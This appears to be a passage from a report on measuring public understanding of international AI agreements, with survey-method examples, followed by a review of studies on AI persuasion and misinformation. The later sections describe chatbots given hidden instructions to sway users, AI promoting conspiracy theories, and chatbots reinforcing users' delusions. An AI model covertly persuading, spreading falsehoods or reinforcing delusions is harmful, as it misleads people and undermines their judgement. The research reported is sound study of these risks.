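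The three kinds of disagreement often occur together, for example, when a company decides how long to test a model before releasing it. A government that asks only the company's engineers may get a good estimate of the chance of an accident. But the company's shareholders and the people who live near a chemical plant that will use the model may still disagree about whether to take that chance.

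## How can the gap between an agreement and public understanding be measured?

Pew asked experts and the public about AI in general, and most older research on elites concerned foreign policy or international organisations. Researchers would have to survey both the public and officials about a particular AI agreement to find out whether the public understands it and whether officials know what the public thinks of it. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

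Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, came closest to measuring this gap. In March 2025 they gave 3,362 public-sector workers, many of them teachers and health workers, a list of AI rules and guidelines, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, and asked which ones they knew. Among British respondents, 8% claimed to know the UK government's framework for using generative AI, but so did 9% of Americans. Esnaashari and colleagues accept that such claims are probably inflated. Supervisors claimed to know more of the documents than other workers did, but the survey can't show whether they knew more or were just readier to say so.

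Other surveys deal with laws or invented proposals. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reported a poll of 1,001 people that measured awareness with a single yes-or-no question. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Zou, Zufall and colleagues, 2026) studied opinion on the same Act, which is a law and not an agreement with other powers. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment used invented proposals, so it could not test whether anyone knew of a real one.

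Governments that ratify the Council of Europe convention have a particular reason to measure what people know about AI. The convention requires them to raise awareness and stimulate an informed public debate about how to use AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Without such measurements, they can't tell whether they are succeeding. Psychology, election studies and polling already have the tools to do this.

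### Five quantities

A survey about one agreement can measure five things.

| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Share of the public who have heard of the agreement | (h − f) / (1 − f) |
| Comprehension | Share who know a given fact about it | (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) |
| Support | Share who favour it after a one-sentence description | s |
| Considered support | Share who favour it after a balanced briefing | b, compared with s |
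| Elites' estimate | Elites' average guess at public support | g, compared with s |

Here h is the share of people who say they have heard of the agreement, f is the share who say they have heard of an invented one, and p is the share who choose the right answer from k options. Elites answer the same questions as the public, which also gives the share of elites who favour the agreement (e) and the gap between elite and public support (e − s).

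#### People who claim to know what doesn't exist

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, asked people how familiar they were with a list of people, events and products, a fifth of which did not exist. Anyone who claimed to know the invented ones was overclaiming. The method still worked when the researchers warned people about the invented items, so a survey on AI agreements could include an invented item and still tell respondents that some items may be false.

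The correction for awareness assumes that everyone who has heard of the real agreement says so, and that the rest claim to have heard of it at the same rate as people claim to have heard of the invented one. If a is the share who have really heard of the real agreement, then h = a + (1 − a)f, and solving for a gives the formula in the table.

Suppose 40% of Americans say they have heard of the Shenzhen understanding and 25% say they have heard of an invented agreement. (All the survey results for Shenzhen here are made up for illustration.) Corrected awareness is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 20%. If 20% of people have heard of the understanding and a quarter of the other 80% wrongly say they have, 40% in all will say they have heard of it.

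The result depends heavily on how plausible the invented agreement sounds. If it sounds less familiar than the real one and only 15% claim to know it, corrected awareness rises to 29%. Many people will have seen pictures of Trump and Xi together and may say yes to anything involving the two of them, so the invented agreement should involve them too. But the researchers must be sure that it is false. Bessent mentioned other safeguards without describing them, so another invented limit on military AI might match a real one. A joint AI laboratory in Hawaii would be safer, because a building is hard to keep secret. The survey should tell respondents at the end that the laboratory does not exist.

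Survey estimates of elites' awareness need their own correction for overclaiming, because knowledgeable people also claim to know things they don't. In a 2015 study by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim to know financial terms that the researchers had made up. If officials overclaim more than voters, a survey that ignores this will exaggerate the difference in awareness between them.

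Psychologists often use a different calculation, which *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* sets out. It gives one score for accuracy, which rises as people accept real items and reject invented ones, and another for their general readiness to claim familiarity. The accuracy score is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the rate at which people claim to know real items, f is the rate for invented ones, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For rates of 40% and 25%, d′ is −0.25 − (−0.67) = 0.42, though few ministers would know how to use that score. The calculation doesn't assume that people have either heard of something or not, and it can use answers on a five-point familiarity scale, which Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* recommends because they contain more detail than yes or no.

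Accuracy may also partly reflect general ability. Paulhus and Harms found that people with high accuracy scores also tended to do well on two standard IQ tests (*Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, 2004). Clever people may know more, but they may also be better at working out which items are likely to exist. A survey could therefore overstate how many well-educated people have heard of an agreement.

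#### People who guess

Some respondents who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will guess it correctly. If c is the share who know the answer and everyone else picks at random from k options, then the share who answer correctly is p = c + (1 − c)/k.

Suppose the survey asks people who claim to have heard of the Shenzhen understanding to pick the form it took from four options, and 55% choose correctly. Corrected for guessing, comprehension in this group is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 40%. Since the group makes up 40% of the public, about 16% of the public know the answer. If the survey asked everyone, some people who had never heard of the understanding might work out the answer from the wording, and measured comprehension could exceed awareness.

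The correction for guessing fails if people who don't know the answer are drawn to the same wrong one. Suppose 30% know that the understanding was spoken and everyone else believes that the presidents signed a treaty. Nobody is guessing, but the formula still reduces the 30% to about 7%. Researchers should therefore report how many people chose each wrong answer. If most of the wrong answers are the same, the public holds a false belief that a government would need to correct, rather than just lacking information.

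The survey should also let people say that they don't know. The correction then becomes c = p − w/(k − 1), where w is the share who answer wrongly. If 40% are right, 15% are wrong and 45% say they don't know, c is 0.40 − 0.15/3 = 35%. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) found that differences between American parties' supporters on knowledge questions were about 40% smaller once features that encourage guessing were removed. Guessing could also produce such differences in a survey about the Shenzhen understanding, because a Trump supporter who knows nothing about it may guess that it is strict, and an opponent may guess that it is empty.

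Some people will look up the answers. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) showed that how often they do so varies considerably between samples. A difference between two countries' scores could therefore come from how often people looked up answers. Asking respondents to promise not to look anything up may help. But looking things up is also a useful civic skill, and researchers could test it by asking a separate group to search for the agreement and report what they find. If most of them got it wrong, the problem would probably be the public record.

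### What makes up the gap

Suppose 80% of elites and 60% of the public support the Shenzhen understanding. Some of this 20-point gap may exist only because elites are older and better educated. To estimate how much, researchers can reweight the public's survey responses to match the elites' age and education, then see how much public support rises.

The calculation is easiest to follow with education alone. Suppose 40% of the public are graduates, and that 75% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support the understanding. Overall public support is then 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60%, which is 20 points below an elite figure of 80%. If 80% of elites are graduates, reweighting the public to match gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70%. Ten of the 20 points are therefore compositional, meaning that they come from the groups' different shares of graduates, and the other ten remain after education is taken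 into account.

Adding age works the same way but needs more people, because some combinations of age and education are rare. Even in the simple example, each graduate counts as two people and each non-graduate as a third of a person, so a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 600 equally weighted people.

The split can also depend on which group the researchers reweight in this kind of calculation, which the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa described in 1955. If elites support the understanding at 80% whatever their education, reweighting them to match the public will not reduce the gap. Reweighting the public to match the elites suits the question of whether people with elite backgrounds would think as elites do, but neither version shows that education changed anyone's mind.

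The elites' estimate of public opinion needs no reweighting. If 60% of the public support the understanding and elites guess 45% on average, their average guess is 15 points too low. That average can hide larger individual errors. If half the elites guess 20% and half guess 70%, the average guess is still 45%, but individual guesses are off by an average of 25 points. Researchers should report both figures and ask the public to make the same guess, since ordinary people often misjudge one another's views too.

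### Choosing whom to ask

The best way to survey the public is to draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, then follow up with people who don't reply. Volunteer online panels are cheaper, but their members may not be typical of the public. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) found that the heaviest internet users were more aware of AI, so an online sample will probably overstate how much the public has heard about it.

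There is no list of elites, so researchers have to make one. They could start with positions that influence military AI, such as seats on the congressional committees for defence and foreign affairs, senior posts in the relevant departments, and roles on the policy teams of AI companies, the defence desks of large newspapers, and in campaign groups. They could then sample people at random from each type of position. The public can criticise a list of positions much more easily than a list of whoever happened to reply.

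The proportion of each group in an elite sample matters as much as the choice of people. If 90% of officials and 60% of campaigners support an agreement, a sample with two officials for each campaigner will show 80% elite support, and one with equal numbers will show 75%. Nobody can settle which mix is right, so researchers would do better to publish the figures for each group and choose the weights before seeing the results. Publishing response rates would also help, because officials who dislike an agreement that their president has praised may be especially unlikely to answer.

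With 300 elites and 1,000 members of the public, a gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, even if both samples are random. The 10 points that remain after reweighting have a margin of about 6. A survey of this size can show that a gap exists, but it can't establish with much confidence that exactly half of the gap comes from differences in the makeup of the two groups.

### Writing fair questions about a vague agreement

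A comprehension question needs a right answer, and few questions about the Shenzhen understanding have one. It would be unfair to ask whether it requires a person to approve every drone strike, because Bessent described its scope in several ways and well-informed people could defend either answer.

Questions about the public record are safer. Researchers could ask whether the two governments have published a signed text, whether an American official described the agreement in an interview, whether Congress voted on it, or whether either side has explained how the agreement will work. "The officials have not said" must be an option wherever it is true. Some people would pick it because it sounds cautious, so it should also appear as a wrong answer to other questions.

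Researchers could test whether the agreement's vague wording affects public support. They could tell a third of respondents that it covers any military decision, another third that it covers major military actions, and the rest that it covers the launch of a major operation. If support is the same in each group, the ambiguity matters little to the public. If support ranges from 45% to 75%, a single figure for "support for the agreement" means little, and each government could choose the wording that suits it.

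American officials now prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the choice of term may also affect how people understand an agreement. People who read that humans must control super intelligence may picture a machine cleverer than any general, rather than the drone they might picture if the sentence said "AI". The survey could test this by giving each term to half of the sample.

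The order of the questions matters because respondents learn from each one. Researchers should ask about awareness first, since any description of the agreement would make respondents aware of it, and then about comprehension. A quiz about missing texts could make respondents more suspicious, so researchers should ask a random half of them whether they support the agreement before the quiz.

### Briefing half of the sample

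Researchers can estimate considered support by asking a randomly chosen half of respondents to read a briefing, then comparing their support with that of the other half, the control group. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the briefing. This method only approximates considered opinion, since people read alone for a few minutes and discuss nothing. Deliberative polls add discussion but take far more time and money.

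The briefing is the hardest part to get right. For Shenzhen, it would have to say what Bessent announced, that Xinhua reported no agreement on military AI, and that nobody has published a text or a way to check compliance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises another point it should include, that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The briefing would also need the best arguments on each side, which might be that even a vague promise gives officers a reason to hesitate, and that it could make people feel safe without changing anything.

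Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is a useful model. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the relevant field, in passages of similar length and detail. In a survey about a real agreement, the agreement's supporters and opponents should also check the passages before anyone else sees them.

Suppose 54% of the briefed group support the Shenzhen understanding, compared with 60% of the control group. With 1,000 people in each group, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of a little over 4 points. The briefing therefore probably lowered support, but perhaps by as little as 2 points. The survey would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

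Some people will skim the briefing, so the survey should test comprehension again afterwards. If comprehension rose from 16% to 72%, two thirds of the people who did not already know the answer learned it. If the other third would have reacted in the same way, full understanding would have lowered support by 9 points, to 51%. That calculation assumes the briefing changed opinions only by teaching people what the question tests, which is doubtful because participants also read arguments.

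A third group could receive only a shortcut, such as a sentence about which well-known organisations support or oppose the agreement. The positions must be real, so the researchers might have to wait for some organisations to take one. If this group's support moved to about the same level as the briefed group's, it would show that people can reach an informed judgement without knowing the terms, much like Lupia's Californian voters.

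### Estimating informed opinion without informing anyone

Researchers can also use an ordinary survey to estimate what an informed public would think, as Larry Bartels did for presidential elections. They compare people who know a lot with otherwise similar people who know little, then assume that everyone, if informed, would answer like the knowledgeable people in their own group. Most studies use regression, which can adjust for many characteristics at once, but the idea also works with just two groups.

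| | Share of the public | Who understand the agreement | Support among those who do | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Non-graduates | 60% | 10% | 32% | 52% |

These invented figures match the earlier ones. 16% of the public understand the agreement, and 60% support it. Graduates make up 40% of the public. Among people who understand the agreement, 60% of graduates and 32% of non-graduates support it. If all graduates and non-graduates answered like the knowledgeable members of their group, support would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 32, or about 43%, which is a minority instead of a majority.

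Scott Althaus applied the method to many American policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Simulated opinion often differed from real opinion by several percentage points, and sometimes the majority view was reversed. The simulated public tended to be more liberal on social questions such as abortion and less keen on expanding the role of government. This is decent evidence that the effects of ignorance don't simply cancel out in polls. The method is also cheap, because it can use surveys from decades ago.

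But the simulation assumes that knowledge explains the difference in support between people who know a lot and similar people who know little. In the example, people who know a lot about the Shenzhen understanding are 20 points less likely to support it. They may have lost confidence when they learned that it has no text, but they may also read more news because they already distrusted the president. A regression can adjust for distrust only if the survey measured it. The briefing experiment avoids this problem, and its invented result, 51% support with full understanding, would suggest that the simulated 43% was too low.

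Most simulations also use general political knowledge, such as who controls Congress, because old surveys asked about it. But a person could know a great deal about Congress without knowing anything about Shenzhen, and Martin Gilens showed in 2001 that specific facts affect opinions separately from general knowledge. Telling Americans that crime had fallen made them less keen to spend more on prisons, and telling them how little of the budget goes on foreign aid made them less keen to cut it.

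The number of informed people in a survey can also be very small. In a survey of 1,000, the figure for non-graduates would rest on about 60 informed people, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the whole public became well informed, politicians and campaigners would change what they said, so opinion might shift in ways that no simulation could predict. Simulated opinion is most useful for choosing which agreements deserve a proper experiment. A campaigner who calls it "what the public really wants" is attributing views to people that they have not expressed.

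### Comparing countries and repeating the survey

Esnaashari and colleagues ran their survey in English in all ten countries, including Poland and Italy, which they note may have affected how well people understood it. Translating a survey can also change its meaning. Bessent spoke of human involvement while Xi spoke of human control, so a Chinese version that used the word for control would describe a stricter agreement than the American one. Two translators should work separately, compare their versions, and test them on a few people who explain aloud what they think each question means.

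People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal, which they attribute to how those respondents tend to use rating scales rather than to stronger support. The researchers relied mainly on choices between two proposals, because someone who rates everything highly still has to pick one. A survey on a real agreement could similarly ask people to choose between that agreement, a stricter version and no agreement.

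Overclaiming also varies between countries, so each country needs its own invented agreement. Nearly half of the South Africans in Esnaashari's survey claimed to know their national AI policy framework, but nearly 30% also claimed to know the British government's. If all the claims about the British document were false, awareness of the South African one, corrected for overclaiming, would be about 29%. The true figure is probably higher, because some South African officials may well have read the British framework.

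A full survey in China about the Shenzhen understanding is unlikely. Foreign researchers need official approval, people may hesitate to criticise something Xi agreed to, and few senior officials would fill in a questionnaire about it. Techniques that hide individual answers could help measure the public's support but would not help with the elite sample. Researchers might have to publish five figures for the United States and two or three for China, and leave the rest blank.

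The first survey should happen soon so that later surveys can measure change. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they published a text there, the right answers to several questions would change, so each question needs a dated answer key. Researchers could then check whether comprehension rose after publication or people kept giving the old answer.

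Asking the same people again shows who has changed their mind, but the first survey may have made them notice news about the agreement. Surveying a fresh sample each time can check for this. Each round also needs a new invented agreement, because earlier respondents know that the previous one is false. Small changes will be hard to detect. If 1,000 people answer about the real agreement and another 1,000 about the invented one, corrected awareness of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the margin for the change between two such surveys is about 7 points.

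### Why a single score misleads

Governments and newspapers like rankings, and these figures could easily be combined into an index of public understanding. The index could, for example, average corrected comprehension and the accuracy of elites' estimates, where accuracy is 100 minus the error in points.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected comprehension | 30% | 80% |
| Public support | 70% | 70% |
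| Elites' estimate of public support | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the estimate | 100 | 50 |
| Index | 65 | 65 |

In Country A, officials know exactly what the public thinks, but few people know what their government has agreed to, so the country needs better public information. In Country B, most people understand the agreement and like it, but officials believe that hardly anyone does and may abandon it for that reason. Country B's officials need to see polling on public understanding and support, and teaching the public more would waste money.

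Changing the weights would separate the two countries but would make other pairs look alike. Adding support as a component would make matters worse, because higher support is not always better. Support could rise after a misleading advertising campaign or fall after an honest briefing. The elite–public gap has the same problem, since the two groups may disagree because they would bear different risks. It is better to publish the five figures side by side.

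### What would count against the prerequisite claim

A single clear case of democratic oversight working without widespread public understanding would refute the strict claim that oversight requires it. This would happen if corrected comprehension of an agreement was below 5%, yet a journalist discovered that the government was breaking it, legislators demanded an explanation, and the government changed course or ministers lost their jobs. The public would have kept control of the agreement even though few people understood it.

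Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as low comprehension and as successful oversight. Otherwise a defender of the claim could always reply that the few people who understood were enough, which is a much weaker claim. Researchers would also have to check that the government changed course because of the pressure, and that the public would have wanted the change after a briefing. If a treaty worked well but nobody could have corrected it if it had worked badly, its success would be evidence about effectiveness, not about oversight. The Kigali amendment might be a good first case, because its record is long enough to study and few people are likely to score well on a test about it.

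Experiments could weaken the claim in another way. If briefed and unbriefed people gave nearly the same answers across many agreements, lack of understanding would not be distorting the public's judgement much. The same would be true if people given only a shortcut reached the same views as those who had read the full briefing. Both findings would need large samples, because a small survey can easily miss a real difference.

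Conversely, the claim would be more plausible, though not proven, if support collapsed whenever people learned the terms, if shortcuts misled them, and if oversight failed wherever comprehension was low. But countries with well-informed publics also tend to have free newspapers and strong parliaments, which could themselves explain better oversight, so researchers would have to compare agreements within the same country as well as between countries. A country where people understand an agreement perfectly but can't remove anyone for breaking it would not count against the claim, because understanding can be necessary for oversight without being enough.

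## How well does public judgement withstand persuasion, falsehood and reliance on AI?

Even a good survey about an AI agreement records only what people think on the day they answer. A week later they may have read a false story about it, heard a president dismiss the subject, or asked a chatbot that somebody has instructed to take sides. No single test measures people's intellectual resilience to such influences, but researchers have tested four abilities that contribute to it.

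| Ability | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Telling true from false | People judge a mixture of true and false claims |
| Changing one's mind for good reasons | People hear a case with or without evidence, and researchers compare how far they move |
| Resisting manipulation | An AI argues for a false or one-sided view, sometimes after a warning |
| Thinking without assistance | People work with AI for a while, then do a similar task alone |

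One of these abilities can weaken another. A person who never changes their mind is very hard to manipulate, but may go on believing that Trump and Xi signed a treaty in Shenzhen after reading that officials have described only a spoken understanding.

### Doubting more or judging better

Suppose people accept 70% of true claims about AI agreements and 40% of false ones. After a campaign warns them about fake news, they accept 55% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones. Both rates have fallen by 15 points, so the gap between them, a simple measure of discernment (the ability to tell true from false), is still 30 points. The accuracy score d′, which psychologists also use for overclaiming, hardly changes either, rising from 0.78 to 0.80. People have become more suspicious but no more discerning, although an evaluation that looked only at false claims would find that belief in them had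 fallen by more than a third.

The suspicion does more harm when a larger share of the claims people come across are true. The table counts a judgement as correct if the person accepts a true claim or rejects a false one.

| | Accept true claims | Accept false claims | Gap | Correct if half of claims are true | Correct if 90% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% | 69% |
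| More suspicious | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 65% | 57% |
| More discerning | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 75% | 71% |

A public that has become more suspicious judges claims as well as before if half of them are true, but much worse if 90% are true, because it now rejects a lot of accurate reporting. Many experiments use equal numbers of true and false items, so they can make a harmful campaign look harmless.

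People are reasonably good at telling true news from false, but slightly too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average difference was large. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from helping them reject false news. However, the false items were stories fact-checkers had already debunked, and subtler falsehoods may be harder to spot. Only 8% of the participants were in Asia or Africa.

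People can also distrust true and false claims alike outside worked examples. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students who scored higher on open-minded thinking rated both true and false news as less reliable. However, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that tips on spotting fake images improved detection without making people doubt real ones. A briefing in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) raised people's chance of ranking a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, though the average gap between their ratings of true and false claims did not change significantly.

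### AI against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with a persuader who, unlike a headline, can answer back. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

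| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

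The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

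These were text conversations between strangers, with people the researchers had paid to take part. A friend or a local councillor talking face to face might be more persuasive than a debating champion typing. The payment also guaranteed that the conversation happened, which a real campaign can't do.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Most people don't use chatbots to argue about policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied whether a chatbot could change people's views during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they gave a randomly chosen group a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever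 the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The group used this version for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary version throughout and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The secret arguments shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is nearly 3 points. A more precise scale based on three questions did show a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

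Both results can be true because people must both receive a message and accept it to be persuaded. The secretly instructed chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. The instructions increased the share of people who heard at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.067 standard deviations on the people reached. Limited exposure therefore explains about a factor of two of the tenfold difference between the results.

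The remaining factor of five must have other causes. In the secret condition, the sentences naming basic income totalled about 54 words per conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open condition, and a passing remark is easy to ignore. Many of the remarks were also weeks old by the final survey, whereas Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended. People who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours showed about three times the average effect, which is consistent with the effect fading over time, although they weren't a random group.

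Some users noticed the bias, and those with the secretly instructed version rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But noticing bias does not seem to protect people much. Participants in the open conversation rated their chatbot as far more biased than the control group rated theirs, and it still changed many of the participants' minds.

A company that wanted to sway opinion on a military AI agreement would have even fewer chances to do so. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and international agreements on AI presumably come up less often. The experiment also made secret persuasion easier in some respects, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics.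 But even 1 percentage point can decide a close election, and the experiment may understate the danger in other respects. Its instructions were deliberately restrained, and a developer could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it.

### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared. Two other experiments followed people up sooner. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, did so after a month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised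 it.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% |

The studies covered different subjects and models, so the rows can't be read as a single curve. But if the 21-point shift on basic income faded as much as the British effects did, only about 3 points would be left within a year, which is still more than the secret arguments produced. A campaign against a treaty may not need lasting effects, because it only has to keep opinion on its side until legislators vote.

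### Facts, true and otherwise

AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The types of persuader, human or AI, that made more claims were more persuasive.

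With 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, a listener would have less than 25 seconds to check each one, and people evidently don't check them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied to them.

The AI models' claims in the 2025 study were mostly accurate (81%), but the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying does not seem to explain the models' persuasiveness, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

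A warning can help people resist persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Participants then talked to a model set up to change their minds. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. But the experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether warned people would also resist an AI that was correcting a mistake, as the suspicious public does in the worked example.

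### AI as a corrector of false beliefs

An AI that can produce relevant facts faster than a debating champion might also be very good at correcting false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI argue against it. In one experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

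In another experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see what made it persuasive. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate, though the experiment could only have detected large differences. It is encouraging that evidence moved people who believe in conspiracies, since they have a reputation for ignoring it.

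False evidence also persuades people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a model without the usual safeguards, the AI lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. About nine in ten of the theories were false. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

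Together, the two papers suggest that people respond to reasons but can't tell during a conversation whether the reasons are any good. Changing one's mind for good reasons therefore requires not only responding to evidence but also checking it, or relying on someone who has.

In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the AI's false claims reversed the damage, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour raised it by at most 9 points.

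Telling the AI to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to correct them roughly intact. Some of the harm remained because accurate claims can still mislead. For instance, Xinhua reported no agreement on military AI, and nobody appears to have published a text. A chatbot could use those two facts to suggest that Bessent invented the Shenzhen understanding, although they don't show that he did.

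Whether AI misleads people also depends on developers' choices. Costello and colleagues compared four leading models and found that three usually promoted a conspiracy theory when asked to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. Most users could not have known about this difference in advance.

People who consult a chatbot usually want an answer, and the chatbot has not been instructed to change their minds. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people in the UK to look into political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups' knowledge improved by about the same amount, with no sign that the chatbots increased belief in misinformation. Asking a chatbot may therefore be a reasonable way to find out what the Council of Europe convention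 requires.

Long conversations with chatbots seriously harm a few people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chats from 19 users who had experienced relatively severe delusional episodes, and found that user and chatbot each reinforced false beliefs the other expressed. These users had sent their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

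### Thinking without the machine

Even a chatbot that gives good answers might leave people less able to think for themselves. In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) warns that citizens who rely on AI to form and revise their political knowledge may lose confidence in their own judgement, and that AI persuasion works best on people who have already begun to let AI think for them. The evidence for these fears is mixed.

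Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In each session they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the AI's help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than in the first session.

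The study's design is too weak to show that this apparent loss of skill is real. The researchers compared people only with their own earlier results, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. Each test had only four new items, so one extra mistake lowered a person's score by 25 percentage points. If the skill were fading, people's unassisted judgements before they talked to the AI should also have got worse, but they did not worsen significantly.

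Randomised experiments in other subjects give clearer results. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and did no detectable harm in the exam. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

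Both experiments show that people can fail to learn something when a machine does it for them. There is less evidence that relying on a machine makes people lose abilities they already have. A voter who never learns to read a treaty because a chatbot summarises it is in the same position as the Turkish students. But most voters would never have read the treaty anyway, so they gain from the summary.

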